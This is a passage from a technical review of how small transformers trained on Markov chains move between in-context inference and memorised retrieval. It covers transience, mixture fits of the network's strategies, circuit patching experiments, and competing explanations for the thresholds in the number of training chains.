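In the standard setup, 64 is the smallest number of training chains at which bigram inference appears, but the network loses it with further training. Its predictions improve on the 64 training chains and its training loss keeps falling, but its predictions on new chains get worse. Researchers call this disappearance of a strategy that works on new chains "transience".

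### The course of the run

The network starts with unigram inference, switches quickly to bigram inference at about step 600, and begins a slow change to bigram retrieval after about 1,000 steps. For ideal predictors at n = 400, the switch to bigram inference lowers the error from 0.49 to 0.10 nats on both training chains and new chains. The change to retrieval removes nearly all of the remaining error on training chains but raises the error on new chains to about 0.7 nats. These error figures are new calculations. Training sequences never come from new chains, so the training loss doesn't penalize errors on them.

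Averaged over all positions in a sequence of 512 states, switching from unigram to bigram inference lowers the ideal loss by about 0.2 nats, and switching from there to bigram retrieval lowers it by another 0.14. The two gains are similar, yet the network makes the first switch within a few hundred steps and the second over tens of thousands. Retrieval is probably harder to learn, since its smaller gain can't be the main reason it comes so much later. Retrieval also takes longer to replace inference when there are more chains, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that above some number of chains it never does.

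### Estimating the mixture of strategies

During the slow replacement, the network's predictions lie between those of the two bigram strategies. Park and colleagues use linear interpolation of algorithms (LIA), the fitted weighted average described earlier, to measure how far the replacement has progressed.

They begin by generating sequences from training chains and recording the network's ten probabilities for the next state. They then calculate the ten probabilities that each strategy would give for the same sequences. Finally, they look for the four weights that minimise the average over sequences of

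Σⱼ ( p(j) − Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(j) )²

where p(j) is the network's probability for state j, pₐ(j) is the probability from strategy a, and wₐ is that strategy's weight. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Without the first condition, the fit could use a large positive weight on one strategy and a negative weight on a similar one to cancel each other out. Park and colleagues minimise squared error instead of KL divergence because it avoids numerical problems, and they report similar results with both when the fit is good.

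The 300 chains for each fit are drawn from only 64 training chains, so the 300 different sequences come from at most 64 different chains.

The fit needs many sequences because different mixtures can give the same prediction on a single sequence. For the context A A B A A B A from the earlier example, unigram retrieval gives B a probability of 0.36, bigram retrieval 0.72 and bigram inference 0.50. If a network predicts 0.61, it could be using the two bigram strategies in equal parts, but a mixture of 69 per cent bigram retrieval and 31 per cent unigram retrieval also gives 0.61. These two mixtures give different predictions on other sequences, so a large sample can distinguish them.

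Repeating the fit for each saved copy of the network shows how each strategy's weight changes during training. At K = 64, unigram inference has most of the weight at first, then bigram inference, and finally bigram retrieval. Bigram inference never dominates as clearly as it does with more chains, because retrieval starts gaining weight soon after the jump. The fitted mixture's error closely follows the network's error on training chains.

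The table shows roughly how each stage of the replacement changes the error at n = 400 for a network that mixes only the two bigram strategies.

| Weight on bigram retrieval | Error on training chains | Error on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The first quarter of the change from bigram inference to retrieval removes almost half of the remaining error on training chains and increases the error on new chains only slightly. The last quarter reduces the error on training chains by about 0.01 nats but increases it on new chains by 0.25 nats. Stopping training partway through the change would therefore keep most of the benefit of retrieval and avoid most of the harm.

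### Predicting the error on new chains

Park and colleagues also used the weights to predict how each saved network would perform on new chains. They calculated the four strategies' predictions for sequences from new chains and averaged them using the weights fitted on training chains. The error of this mixture fell and then rose again during training, much as the network's actual error did. The fit used no data from new chains, so this is a real test of the method.

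The predicted error was always slightly too high. Park and colleagues conclude that the mixture describes the network imperfectly and that the network probably combines its strategies somewhat better on unfamiliar sequences. They conjecture that bigram retrieval develops on top of bigram inference, and that a circuit triggers retrieval more readily on training chains. The network would then rely a little more on inference on new chains than the fitted weights imply.

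The direction of the gap supports this conjecture. If the weights instead varied at random from sequence to sequence, with the same average on both kinds of chain, LIA's predicted error would be too low, whereas Park and colleagues found it too high. For example, a network that used pure inference on half of the new sequences and pure retrieval on the other half would have an average error of about 0.40 nats. LIA would model this as an even mixture and predict an error of about 0.25 nats, because averaging two predictions cancels part of their errors.

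Any such circuit must have a weak effect in this run, because the network's error on new chains rises after step 1,000. The error would not rise if the network could reliably recognise new chains and use bigram inference on them.

### A different order with 128 chains

With 128 chains and learned position embeddings, both bigram strategies appeared only after a long stage of unigram retrieval. This run shows why Park and colleagues wanted a method that uses more than the loss. The error on training chains fell smoothly throughout, without showing the changes in strategy. The LIA weights did show them, as did the error on new chains, which shifted sharply when bigram inference appeared.

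The training error barely changed because, at n = 400, ideal unigram retrieval and ideal bigram inference have about the same error on training chains. Unigram retrieval picks the wrong one of the 128 training chains in at most about a fifth of sequences, so its average error is very roughly 0.1 nats. On a new chain, however, unigram retrieval can't pick the right chain because it isn't in the training set, while bigram inference still has an error of only 0.10.

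### How good is the fit?

The residual, the average squared error left after the fit, was on the order of 0.001 in most settings and rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. Park and colleagues consider both values negligible because the probabilities in a prediction sum to one.

A more useful comparison is the distance between the strategies themselves. On training chains at n = 400, the average squared distance between bigram inference and unigram inference is about 0.06, so a residual of 0.005 is small where one replaces the other. The two bigram strategies are only about 0.016 apart. If a network mixed them evenly, describing it as pure retrieval would leave a squared error of only 0.004. At the boundary between these two strategies, a residual of 0.005 would therefore be large. (Park and colleagues define the residual as the squared error that the fit minimises but also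 call it a Euclidean distance. If they plotted the distance without squaring it, the fit is much closer than this comparison implies.)

They also checked whether LIA would find phases with any set of strategies. They replaced the four strategies with four arbitrary ones:

- a fixed random transition matrix;
- a fixed random distribution over states;
- a probability of 0.2 for every even-numbered state and zero for every odd one;
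- a probability of 1 for state 0.

The weights of these arbitrary strategies stayed nearly constant throughout training. When Park and colleagues fitted all eight strategies together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight, and the original four showed the same phases as before.

This control shows that the fitting procedure alone does not create the phases. The test is easy to pass, though, because none of the arbitrary strategies uses the context beyond the current state. A harder test would add plausible alternatives, such as bigram inference with different pseudo-counts.

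Pseudo-counts can distort the fit. Suppose a network counts transitions but adds two imaginary observations of each transition instead of one. After 40 visits to the current state, its prediction is five-sixths of the standard bigram prediction plus one-sixth of a uniform guess. The unigram prediction is nearly uniform, so LIA would give unigram inference a weight of about 0.17, even though the network never predicts from state frequencies. The residual would stay small, so checking it would not reveal the error.

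Strategies with similar predictions make this worse. With only two strategies, a and b, the fitted weight on a is

w = average of ( p − p_b )·( p_a − p_b ) / average of | p_a − p_b |²

where the dot means multiplying the two differences state by state and adding up the results. The denominator is small when the strategies nearly agree. For the two bigram strategies, a deviation with a squared size of 0.001 could shift the weight by as much as 0.25 if it pointed from one strategy towards the other. The two retrieval strategies are even harder to separate, because they make nearly the same predictions on 64 training chains at this length.

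### What a good fit can't show

Even a perfect fit would describe only the network's outputs, as the error curves do, and a single method could produce the same outputs. For example, a network could start from the stored row of the most likely chain, treat it as 40 imaginary transitions, and add the transitions it has counted. After 40 real visits to the current state, its prediction would be an even average of the stored row and the observed frequencies. LIA would then give roughly equal weight to retrieval and inference, even though the network was making one estimate.

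Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by measuring the share of retrieval for each current state. The share would be the same for every state if the model combines separate strategies with fixed weights, but smaller for states that appear more often in the context if the model forms a single estimate.

The fit also can't show how a network combines separate strategies. Transformer layers add their outputs before the final conversion to probabilities, so two circuits would most naturally multiply their probabilities (and rescale them to sum to one) instead of averaging them. But for an equal mix of a typical row and a uniform guess, the results of the two methods differ by a squared distance of about 0.001, which is no larger than the usual residual.

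Park and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of saved copies of the network dominated by bigram inference with those of copies dominated by bigram retrieval. The averages correlated strongly with the patterns of copies saved during the transition between the two strategies. This is consistent with a gradual mixture, but a single attention head that slowly changed its function would probably produce similar patterns.

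Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain transience without competing circuits. They studied linear regression with kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and can't learn new features. With more training data, these machines first learned the average of the training tasks, then came close to the generalising solution, and finally memorised the training tasks. Their error on training tasks fell throughout, while their error on new tasks fell and then rose.

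Turnbull and Simon argue that the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. Kernel machines learn simple parts of a function before complex ones, so they reach the generalising solution first. The theory also correctly predicted that transformers would memorise much later if the training tasks lacked certain complex statistical patterns, even with the same number of tasks.

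On this account, a shift in fitted weights would reflect one solution becoming more detailed, not one algorithm replacing another. But the theory covers regression, and nobody has derived the same sequence for Markov chains. The account also fits the slow second change better than the jump at step 600, when the network develops an induction head within a few hundred steps.

### Continuing a repeating pattern

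The earlier test with the repeated states 0, 1, 2 shows the change in strategy without any fitting. Park and colleagues let saved networks continue the pattern, always choosing the most probable next state. A network dominated by unigram inference gave the same probabilities whatever the last state was, so it couldn't follow the order. Accuracy was 100 per cent in the bigram inference phase and fell to one third once bigram retrieval returned.

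The perfect score requires only that the correct state be ranked as the most likely. After a single 0→1 transition, bigram inference already does this, predicting that the next move from state 0 will be to 1 with probability 2/11 and to each other state with probability 1/11. Retrieval should usually fail, because a stored chain can continue the pattern only if its most likely transitions include 0→1, 1→2 and 2→0. A random chain has a one in a thousand chance of meeting this condition, and the chance that at least one of 64 chains meets it is about 6 per cent.

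The score of one third isn't enough to identify retrieval, since a network that predicted the same one of the three states every time would also be right a third of the time. The generated sequences distinguish the two, because a network using retrieval still changes its prediction with the current state.

### Transience in image classification

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of transience with a different task. The transformers received eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. The context always included examples of the character in the ninth image, so the networks could copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the networks could memorise the labels instead.

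To test for copying, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels in the context with 0 and 1, which made the memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy reached its peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

Several factors that slowed this decline also favour inference on Markov chains. More characters led to a higher peak and a slower decline, much as more chains delay the return to retrieval. Singh and colleagues reduced transience by penalising large weights in only the MLPs, but not by penalising them in only the attention layers. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that narrow MLPs suppress retrieval.

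In the image task, wider vectors made copying last longer, which Singh and colleagues attribute to less competition between the two strategies for space. On Markov chains, wider vectors instead favoured retrieval, even though the wider networks trained for fewer steps.

### Strategies that help each other

In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and only two labelled images in the context. The final strategy was a hybrid they call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network used a memorised link between image and label, but relied on the right label appearing somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong image. Without that label, its accuracy was barely above chance.

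The copying strategy and the final one used the same second layer. During copying, the first layer attended to the previous item, as in an induction head. Later it attended mainly to the current item, and this change turned the copying strategy into the final one. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues took copies of the network from different points in training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of the run. This hardly changed the behaviour of copies taken after the earliest stage. When they froze the first layer instead, the network's strategy stopped changing.

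The shared layer also helped copying to develop. Networks trained on data that only copying could solve plateaued for a long time. When Singh and colleagues gave such a network the second layer of a network that had reached the final strategy, it quickly learned to copy. The term "coopetition" refers to this combination of cooperation and competition. However, a network that had fully learned the final strategy on other data never developed copying afterwards.

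They summarised these interactions in a small model with the loss

( E₁ + μ ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

Here E₁ is the error of the copying strategy, which consists of parts a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of the final strategy, which consists of parts d, b and c. The strategies cooperate because they share b and c, and they compete because the last term penalises the model for having both a and d. The constant μ gives the final strategy a lasting advantage, because perfect copying leaves a loss of μ × E₂, while a perfect final strategy reduces the product to zero.

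In simulations, a had 20 numbers and d had 160, so the model learned copying first. It then lost copying as d developed. With μ = 0, the model kept the faster strategy. Singh and colleagues therefore tried to make copying as accurate as the final strategy by putting an exact copy of the test image in the context, instead of another drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted in both the small transformer and the larger kind from 2023.

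### What carries over to Markov chains

Retrieval resembles the final strategy in the image task because both need the context to select something the network has memorised. Retrieval may also block bigram inference below 64 chains, just as the final strategy could block copying.

Gibson and colleagues found that both bigram strategies use a first layer that attends to the previous state, but differ in the second layer. The reverse was true in the image task, where the strategies shared the second layer. Bigram inference also develops without help from retrieval, because it appears even with unlimited chains, when there is nothing to retrieve. If the strategies cooperate here, bigram inference more likely helps bigram retrieval, by training the first layer that both use. Nobody has yet tested this by exchanging layers between saved copies of the model, as Singh and colleagues did for the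 image task.

The constant μ corresponds to the error that bigram inference makes because its context is limited. This error matters less as the training sequences get longer. For 64 chains, the average advantage of ideal bigram retrieval in the training loss is about 0.19 nats at L = 256, 0.14 at L = 512 and 0.06 at L = 2,048. Longer sequences should therefore weaken the pressure towards retrieval and make bigram inference disappear more slowly. They can't remove the pressure completely, since no finite sequence reveals the exact transition probabilities.

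## The circuits behind the strategies and the two thresholds in the number of chains

A weighted average of four strategies can match a network's predictions without showing which parts of the network produce them. Park and colleagues found that their networks' attention maps, which show how much each position attends to every earlier one, changed along with the dominant strategy. They also tried to reconstruct the rows of the training chains' transition matrices from the MLP neurons. The reconstructed rows had an average KL divergence from the true rows of 0.09 at K = 4 and 0.17 at K = 2,048, compared with 0.34 for a random network.

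Both results are correlations, and the figure for K = 2,048 shows why that matters. That network keeps using bigram inference until training ends, so its predictions give no sign of stored chains, yet its neurons match the training rows better than those of a random network. A network can hold information that it doesn't use. To find out what a part does, researchers have to change it and see how the predictions change, which is what Gibson and colleagues did. (Figures below without a named source are new calculations.)

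### What the attention layers look at

Gibson and colleagues first measured attention in saved copies of their networks. They calculated the share of the first layer's attention that goes to the previous state, and a matching score, which is the share of the second layer's attention that goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. With ten states, uniform attention gives a matching score of about 0.1, and a perfect induction head gives 1. They also calculated the effective number of positions each layer attends to, which is 256 if the layer spreads its attention evenly over 256 positions and 1 if it attends to a single position.

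Each strategy has its own pattern:

| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference (1-Gen) | Averages over the sequence | Not needed |
| Unigram retrieval (1-Mem) | Averages over the sequence | Minor role |
| Bigram inference (2-Gen) | Attends to the previous state | Matches the current state |
| Bigram retrieval (2-Mem) | Attends to the previous state | Averages over the sequence |

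### Cutting one connection at a time

Because the parts of a transformer add their outputs together, researchers can remove one part's contribution to a later part without changing the others. Gibson and colleagues treated each contribution as a connection between two parts. They also split each attention layer into its query (computed at the current position), its key (computed at earlier positions and compared with the query) and its weighted average. This gave 23 connections.

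To test a connection, they ran the network on 512 sequences and replaced the vector passing along it with that vector's average over all the sequences. This removes the information specific to each sequence. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, and kept the connections for which the divergence was large.

A connection can look unimportant on its own because another one carries the same information. Gibson and colleagues therefore also cut all the discarded connections at once, then added or removed single connections to test whether the remaining circuit was sufficient and necessary. This led to a few corrections, such as dropping a direct link from the current state to the output for bigram retrieval.

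The circuit for unigram inference is the simplest. The first attention layer averages the states in the sequence, which gives their frequencies, and the first MLP turns these frequencies into a prediction. The current state has almost no influence.

Unigram retrieval starts with the same average, but the first MLP also receives the current state, and the two MLPs together produce the stored row.

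For bigram inference, they found the expected induction head, except that the second layer compares and averages vectors that have already passed through the first MLP. In the textbook version, the second layer reads the states directly. The MLP isn't essential for this, since Edelman and colleagues found induction heads in networks without MLPs.

### How bigram retrieval works

The circuit for bigram retrieval was new. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP encodes the pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP decodes the average together with the current state:

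φₙ = (1/n) × Σᵢ λ(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

P(next = j) = ψⱼ(xₙ, φₙ)

Here φₙ is the pooled vector and ψ is the function that the second MLP and the output layer compute. Gibson and colleagues call φₙ a "task vector" because it gives the rest of the network information about which chain produced the sequence.

The sticky and alternating chains show how an average can identify a chain. Suppose λ is a single number for each pair, the logarithm of the pair's probability under the alternating chain divided by its probability under the sticky chain. This is −1.50 for A→A, 2.08 for A→B, 0.69 for B→A and −1.10 for B→B. The sequence A A B A A B A contains each of the first three transitions twice, so the average is 0.42. Multiplying by the six transitions gives 2.54. Subtracting 0.47 for the opening A, because the sticky chain spends more time in A, gives log odds of 2.07 in favour of the alternating chain. This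 corresponds to a weight of 0.89, as in the earlier calculation, and the decoder can combine it with the current state to give B a probability of 0.72.

With more chains, the network needs more such numbers, but only up to a limit. The likelihoods of all the chains depend on the context only through its opening state and the frequencies of the C² possible pairs. With ten states, a pooled vector of about 100 numbers could therefore hold everything a retriever needs for any K, while the vectors in the standard network have 64.

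The first MLP is necessary because attention alone only adds a contribution from the previous state to one from the current state. Averaging these sums over the sequence leaves only the frequencies of single states. For example, a repeating A A B B and a repeating A B would have the same average, since both are half As and half Bs. If the MLP gives each pair of states its own code, the averages differ, because A→A makes up a quarter of the transitions in the first sequence and none in the second. This helps explain why narrow MLPs suppress bigram retrieval in Park and colleagues' experiments.

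An ideal retriever needs the number of transitions, which the equation's average leaves out. If the example had 60 transitions instead of six, in the same proportions, the average would still be 0.42, but the log odds would be about 25 and the prediction for B would rise from 0.72 to 0.80. A trained network could get the length from the opening state, which has no predecessor. If that state has a distinctive code, the code makes up 1/n of the average. The circuit diagram doesn't show whether trained networks do this.

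### Moving the pooled vector to another sequence

If the pooled vector identifies the chain, moving it from one sequence to another should change which chain the network uses. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on a sequence from chain A and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the same network on a sequence from chain B, but replaced that layer's output with the saved vectors. This is called patching.

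The network then predicted with chain A's matrix, although its input came from chain B. More precisely, its predictions resembled those of an ideal bigram retriever that inferred the chain from the first sequence and then used the matrix row for the second sequence's current state. The swap also worked in the other direction, and it worked for unigram retrieval when the output of the first attention layer was moved instead.

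The patching result is much stronger evidence than the attention maps. Patching shows what information a connection carries, while cutting the connection shows only that the information matters. The result also confirms that the current state reaches the decoder by a separate route, because the patched network still responded to the current state of the sequence it was reading.

The pooled vector might identify the chain directly, or it might encode pair frequencies, from which the second MLP would compute the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from the vector, and compared the results with those for reference vectors optimised to carry one kind or the other. The networks' vectors held less information about pair frequencies than even the reference vectors optimised to identify chains. When K was small enough for the network's width, the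 networks' vectors also held more information about the chain's identity than the reference vectors optimised for pair frequencies. This suggests that the pooled vector identifies the chain directly.

The circuit fits less well in the range of K where bigram inference appears and is later replaced by bigram retrieval. Gibson and colleagues traced bigram retrieval in a network trained on 32 chains, which never goes through a phase of bigram inference. At K = 64 and K = 128, the same connections alone didn't reproduce the network's predictions well, and adding single connections helped only a little. Patching still worked at both values, so these networks do use a pooled vector, but more of their connections matter. Park and colleagues had conjectured that bigram retrieval develops on top of bigram inference, and leftover connections from an induction head would fit that idea. Tracing the circuit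 of a network halfway through the replacement would be the most direct check, but nobody has done this.

### The lower threshold as a race

Bigram inference appears only above a certain number of chains, which Gibson and colleagues call K₁*. They estimated it at about 94, the smallest K at which a network's matching score passed 0.45 during the first 10,000 steps. Park and colleagues reported 64, which is compatible with this estimate because they tested only powers of two and used longer sequences.

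In the search, the matching score never got high during training when the number of chains was below the threshold, so these networks don't form an induction head. The error maps had left open the possibility that they form one but don't use it.

Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold by whether the induction head or unigram retrieval develops first. The induction head takes about the same number of steps to form at any K, whereas memorising the chains takes longer when there are more of them. With few chains, retrieval develops first, and an induction head would then improve predictions too little for training to form one.

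They illustrate this with a network that mixes two circuits, a and b:

P = g × Pₐ + (1 − g) × P_b

Here P is the probability of the actual next state and g is a weight between 0 and 1. Training raises g whenever circuit a gives the actual next state a higher probability than circuit b does. The circuit with less weight also learns more slowly. At g = 0.9, for example, the gradient for circuit b's parameters carries a factor of only 0.1. If g adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which circuit dominates, even when the other would eventually have predicted better. This is an analogy, because a transformer has no single number that corresponds to g.

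In a race, the winner near the threshold should also depend partly on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on K = 94 chains from different random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. If the threshold only marked how many chains fit in the network, the starting weights should matter much less.

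A simpler explanation, which needs to be ruled out, is that the threshold might just be the point where bigram inference becomes better than unigram retrieval, with no race involved. Unigram retrieval becomes less accurate as K grows, while bigram inference does not. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors on sequences of 256 states and found that the two curves cross.

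Their first intervention is evidence against this. They reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth. This made only the induction head learn more slowly. It did not change how the network calculates its predictions, the data, or the accuracy of any strategy, yet the threshold roughly doubled. The slowdown affected just one of the induction head's two steps, which may be why a tenfold reduction did not have a larger effect.

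The second intervention sped up memorisation. Gibson and colleagues gave the second MLP a learned vector for the chain that had generated the sequence, so the network no longer had to infer which chain it was. This raised the threshold about tenfold. The intervention is a less clean test of speed, because knowing the chain also makes retrieval more accurate, especially in short contexts. But it shows that storage isn't the limit at K = 94, since networks trained on several hundred chains now favoured memorisation. Ordinary networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains also memorise them later in training, which supports the same conclusion.

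The race would also explain why learned position embeddings, which delay the induction head, raised this threshold in Park and colleagues' experiments.

### A race in a simpler task

The explanation comes from earlier work on classification. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a transformer with one attention layer on a fixed set of K items. Each item was a random list of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The network saw n = 100 labelled items in its context and had to label a copy of one of them. It could copy the label from the context or memorise the labels of all K items. Networks switched from memorising to copying at around K = 10,000.

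Nguyen and Reddy analysed a simplified network in which the MLP memorises, the attention layer copies, and their scores are added. The circuits share no weights, but they still compete. The copying circuit grows at a rate proportional to c/n, where c is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. c starts at one half and falls as the MLP memorises more labels, which leaves fewer errors for copying to correct.

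Copying therefore develops only if

time needed to learn copying < 2 × ∫ c(t) dt

where the left side is the time copying would take if the MLP memorised nothing, and the integral runs over the whole of training. There are two ways to satisfy this condition. If the MLP has too little capacity to memorise all the items, c never reaches zero, the integral grows without limit, and copying always develops eventually. If the MLP can memorise everything, the integral is finite and the outcome depends on which circuit learns faster.

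To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 items. The integral was finite every time and grew roughly as K^0.7. The MLP could therefore have memorised several times the threshold number of items, and the networks switched to copying because it was faster to learn.

The theory also predicts how the threshold depends on context length. The time needed to learn copying is proportional to n, because the useful item is one among n. Setting n equal to K^0.7 gives a threshold proportional to n^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore raises the threshold about 2.7 times, which favours memorising.

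Applying this rule to Markov chains would be a mistake. In the classification task, the MLP memorises a label from the item alone, so a longer context slows down only copying. With Markov chains, both circuits have to read the context, so the sequence length L may change the speed of both. However, in one AdamW test by Gibson and colleagues that trained on every position, the time to the jump hardly changed with L.

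The time a network takes to learn to copy also depends exponentially on how strongly its attention layer matches at the start of training, so small random differences between networks can decide whether they learn to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to the threshold. As with the networks trained on Markov chains, each one either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

In another test, every context had exactly 50 labels of each kind, and far fewer networks learned to copy. When labels are random instead, the more common label in a context is slightly more likely to be the right one, and this weak signal normally pushes the attention layer in the useful direction. The induction head for Markov chains depends on similar weak signals early in training.

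Copying is perfectly accurate in this task, so its later disappearance is harder to explain than that of bigram inference. Once a network copies well, memorising becomes very slow because few errors remain. Nguyen and Reddy found that copying faded only when training penalised large attention weights much more heavily than large MLP weights. With Markov chains, bigram inference always leaves some error that retrieval can remove, so the network can shift towards memorisation without a special penalty.

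### The upper threshold as a storage limit

Gibson and colleagues propose an upper threshold, K₂*, beyond which bigram retrieval never replaces bigram inference. They measured the time from the appearance of bigram inference until the training loss fell below that of ideal bigram inference, which requires some knowledge of the stored chains. Apart from a linear offset, the times followed

time ∝ 1 / (K₂* − K)^γ

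with γ close to 2 and K₂* close to 7,000. A curve of this kind goes to infinity as K approaches K₂*.

The estimate depends on extrapolation. The formula rises by only about a third between K = 128 and K = 1,024, but it reaches nearly twice its K = 128 value by K = 2,048 and between five and six times that value by K = 4,096. Evidence for a true divergence, rather than a steady slowdown, must therefore come from runs with thousands of chains, which take the longest to finish. Gibson and colleagues note that the loss keeps falling slowly in such runs, so a network that seems to have settled on bigram inference might still memorise its chains later.

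Their other estimate comes from the fraction of individual chains that each network would memorise if training continued indefinitely. Past about 256 chains, this fraction fell along a straight line that reaches zero near K = 5,000. The two estimates agree reasonably well, although both extrapolate from the same kind of network and could share an error.

The straight-line fall to zero in the fraction of chains memorised implies that extra chains interfere with the ones the network might otherwise have stored, perhaps because it can no longer tell them apart well enough to look up the right row. With a storage limit alone, the fraction would keep shrinking as K grew but never reach zero. For example, a network with room for 500 chains could still memorise 500 out of 5,000, or a tenth.

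A storage limit is a plausible explanation for the upper threshold but not for the lower one. The attention layers and MLPs of Gibson and colleagues' network have about 90,000 weights in total. At the lower threshold, 94 chains have 8,460 free transition probabilities, less than a tenth of the number of weights. At the upper threshold, 7,000 chains have 630,000, or seven for every weight. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a network doesn't have to store each probability exactly.

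### Where the bottleneck is

To see which part of the retrieval circuit runs out of capacity, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model with only the essential steps. It receives pairs of neighbouring states directly, encodes each pair with one MLP, averages the results, and decodes the average and the current state with a second MLP. It has no attention, so it can't form an induction head. They varied the size of the pooled vector and the depth of each MLP, and searched for the K at which the model stopped outperforming ideal bigram inference on its training chains.

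A deeper encoder hardly changed this limit, but removing one hidden layer from the decoder reduced it tenfold. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the pooled vector, as long as the vector had fewer than C² = 100 numbers. The difficulty therefore lies in fitting enough distinct chains into the pooled vector and, above all, in turning that vector back into the right transition probabilities, rather than in encoding the pairs.

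In the full network, the decoder is the second MLP, which has about 33,000 weights. That equals the number of free probabilities in 364 chains, which is not far above the 256 chains at which the memorised fraction starts to fall. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, since the count doesn't include how precisely the network stores each probability.

The small model also unexpectedly learned bigram inference without an induction head when its pooled vector had at least about 100 numbers and K was very large. A vector of this size can hold the frequencies of all 100 pairs of states, and the decoder can read off what usually follows the current state. Gibson and colleagues found the same in a full transformer with vectors of about 100 numbers. When they forced its second attention layer to average uniformly, which rules out an induction head, all four phases still appeared.

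Knowing a network's algorithmic phase is therefore not enough to identify its circuit. Two networks can make the same predictions on new chains, one by matching the current state and the other by decoding an average. In the standard network, the matching score shows that the induction head produces these predictions.

### Capacity without a race

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), Lu, Letey and colleagues studied a model in which learning speed can't matter. The task is linear regression, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, with K lists of d hidden numbers in the training set and n examples in each context. The model has no MLPs and a single attention layer without the usual exponential weighting.

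After some simplification, the model's prediction is a weighted sum of quantities calculated from the context, and the weights form a d × (d + 1) table Γ. Because the prediction is linear in Γ, Lu and colleagues could find the best weights for a given training set with a formula (ridge regression, which also penalises large weights). This involves no training steps, so the model can't learn one part before another.

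The model still tends to memorise the training tasks when there are few of them, and to learn a method that works on new tasks when there are many. Lu and colleagues calculated its behaviour in the limit of very large d, where K and n grow in proportion to d and the number of training sequences grows in proportion to d². The transition between the two behaviours depends on how K compares with d. When K is comparable to d, K lists of d numbers contain about as many values as the model has weights, but this alone doesn't prove that storage causes the transition.

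Lu and colleagues wanted to explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in regression, and they report that the number of tasks full transformers need grows similarly with d. Their result shows that a switch from memorising to generalising doesn't require a race, but leaves open whether one also takes place in networks that learn step by step.

### How both accounts can be right

The two accounts answer different questions. Nguyen and Reddy ask which solution a network reaches first, while Lu and colleagues ask which one is best for a given model and training set. Gibson and colleagues found that a network trained on Markov chains can have a threshold of each kind:

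| Number of chains | Course of training | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Retrieval, with no induction head | Retrieval develops first |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Bigram inference, then bigram retrieval | The induction head forms first, but the network can still store chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Bigram inference for as long as training lasts | The network can't store and retrieve the chains well enough |

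The two thresholds explain why experiments on the same question can seem to disagree. Researchers will find the lower threshold if they record whether a network ever generalises, and the upper one if they check whether it still generalises after very long training. Raventós and colleagues defined the threshold by the direction in which further training moves a network, which corresponds to the upper threshold.

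Park and colleagues' network with 2,048 chains was still using bigram inference after 108,000 steps. Since 2,048 is well below 7,000, the table implies that a long enough run should bring retrieval back. Wurgaft and colleagues expect memorisation to become the dominant strategy eventually at every number of tasks they tested, which is consistent with an upper threshold if all of their tests fell below it.

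The last row of the table is the least certain, because no finite run can show that a network will never memorise. A stronger test would be to shift the threshold deliberately. If the decoder is the bottleneck, adding a hidden layer to the second MLP of the full transformer should raise K₂* substantially, while deepening the first MLP should have little effect.

### Does context length switch circuits?

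Gibson and colleagues compared networks trained on different numbers of chains and saved at different times, but they didn't test whether a single trained network uses one circuit in short contexts and another in long ones. They averaged their scores for matching and for attention to the previous state, as well as the comparison in the patching test, over all positions in a sequence. These averages wouldn't reveal a change of circuit between, say, 20 and 200 states.

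Their findings suggest that such a change probably wouldn't start in the second attention layer, because the proportion of matching positions stays about the same as the context grows.

The first layer is a better candidate, because the previous state's share of its attention can shrink in long contexts. A network could then use pairs of states in short contexts and drift towards using state frequencies in long ones, with no change to its weights. This would fit the early ascent that Park and colleagues found with 16 chains, where they infer a move from bigram retrieval to unigram inference. The drift would do little harm to predictions on training chains, because the state frequencies in a long context are usually enough to identify one of 16 chains. Measuring the first layer's attention separately at each position would show whether the drift occurs.

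The decoder's behaviour could also change. The pooled vector is an average, so it becomes less noisy as the context grows, and the second MLP might respond differently once it is clear whether the vector matches a stored chain.

Researchers could test this by patching the pooled vector from a context of 400 states into a context of 20 states from the same chain. If the network uses bigram retrieval at both lengths and only lacks evidence in the short context, its prediction there should become almost as accurate as in the long one. If another circuit controls short contexts, the new vector should make much less difference.

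## Predicting the winner from accuracy and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues try to predict which strategy a network uses from how accurately each strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under limited resources. Circuit studies instead look inside the network to see how it retrieves or infers.

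### Three settings, two predictors

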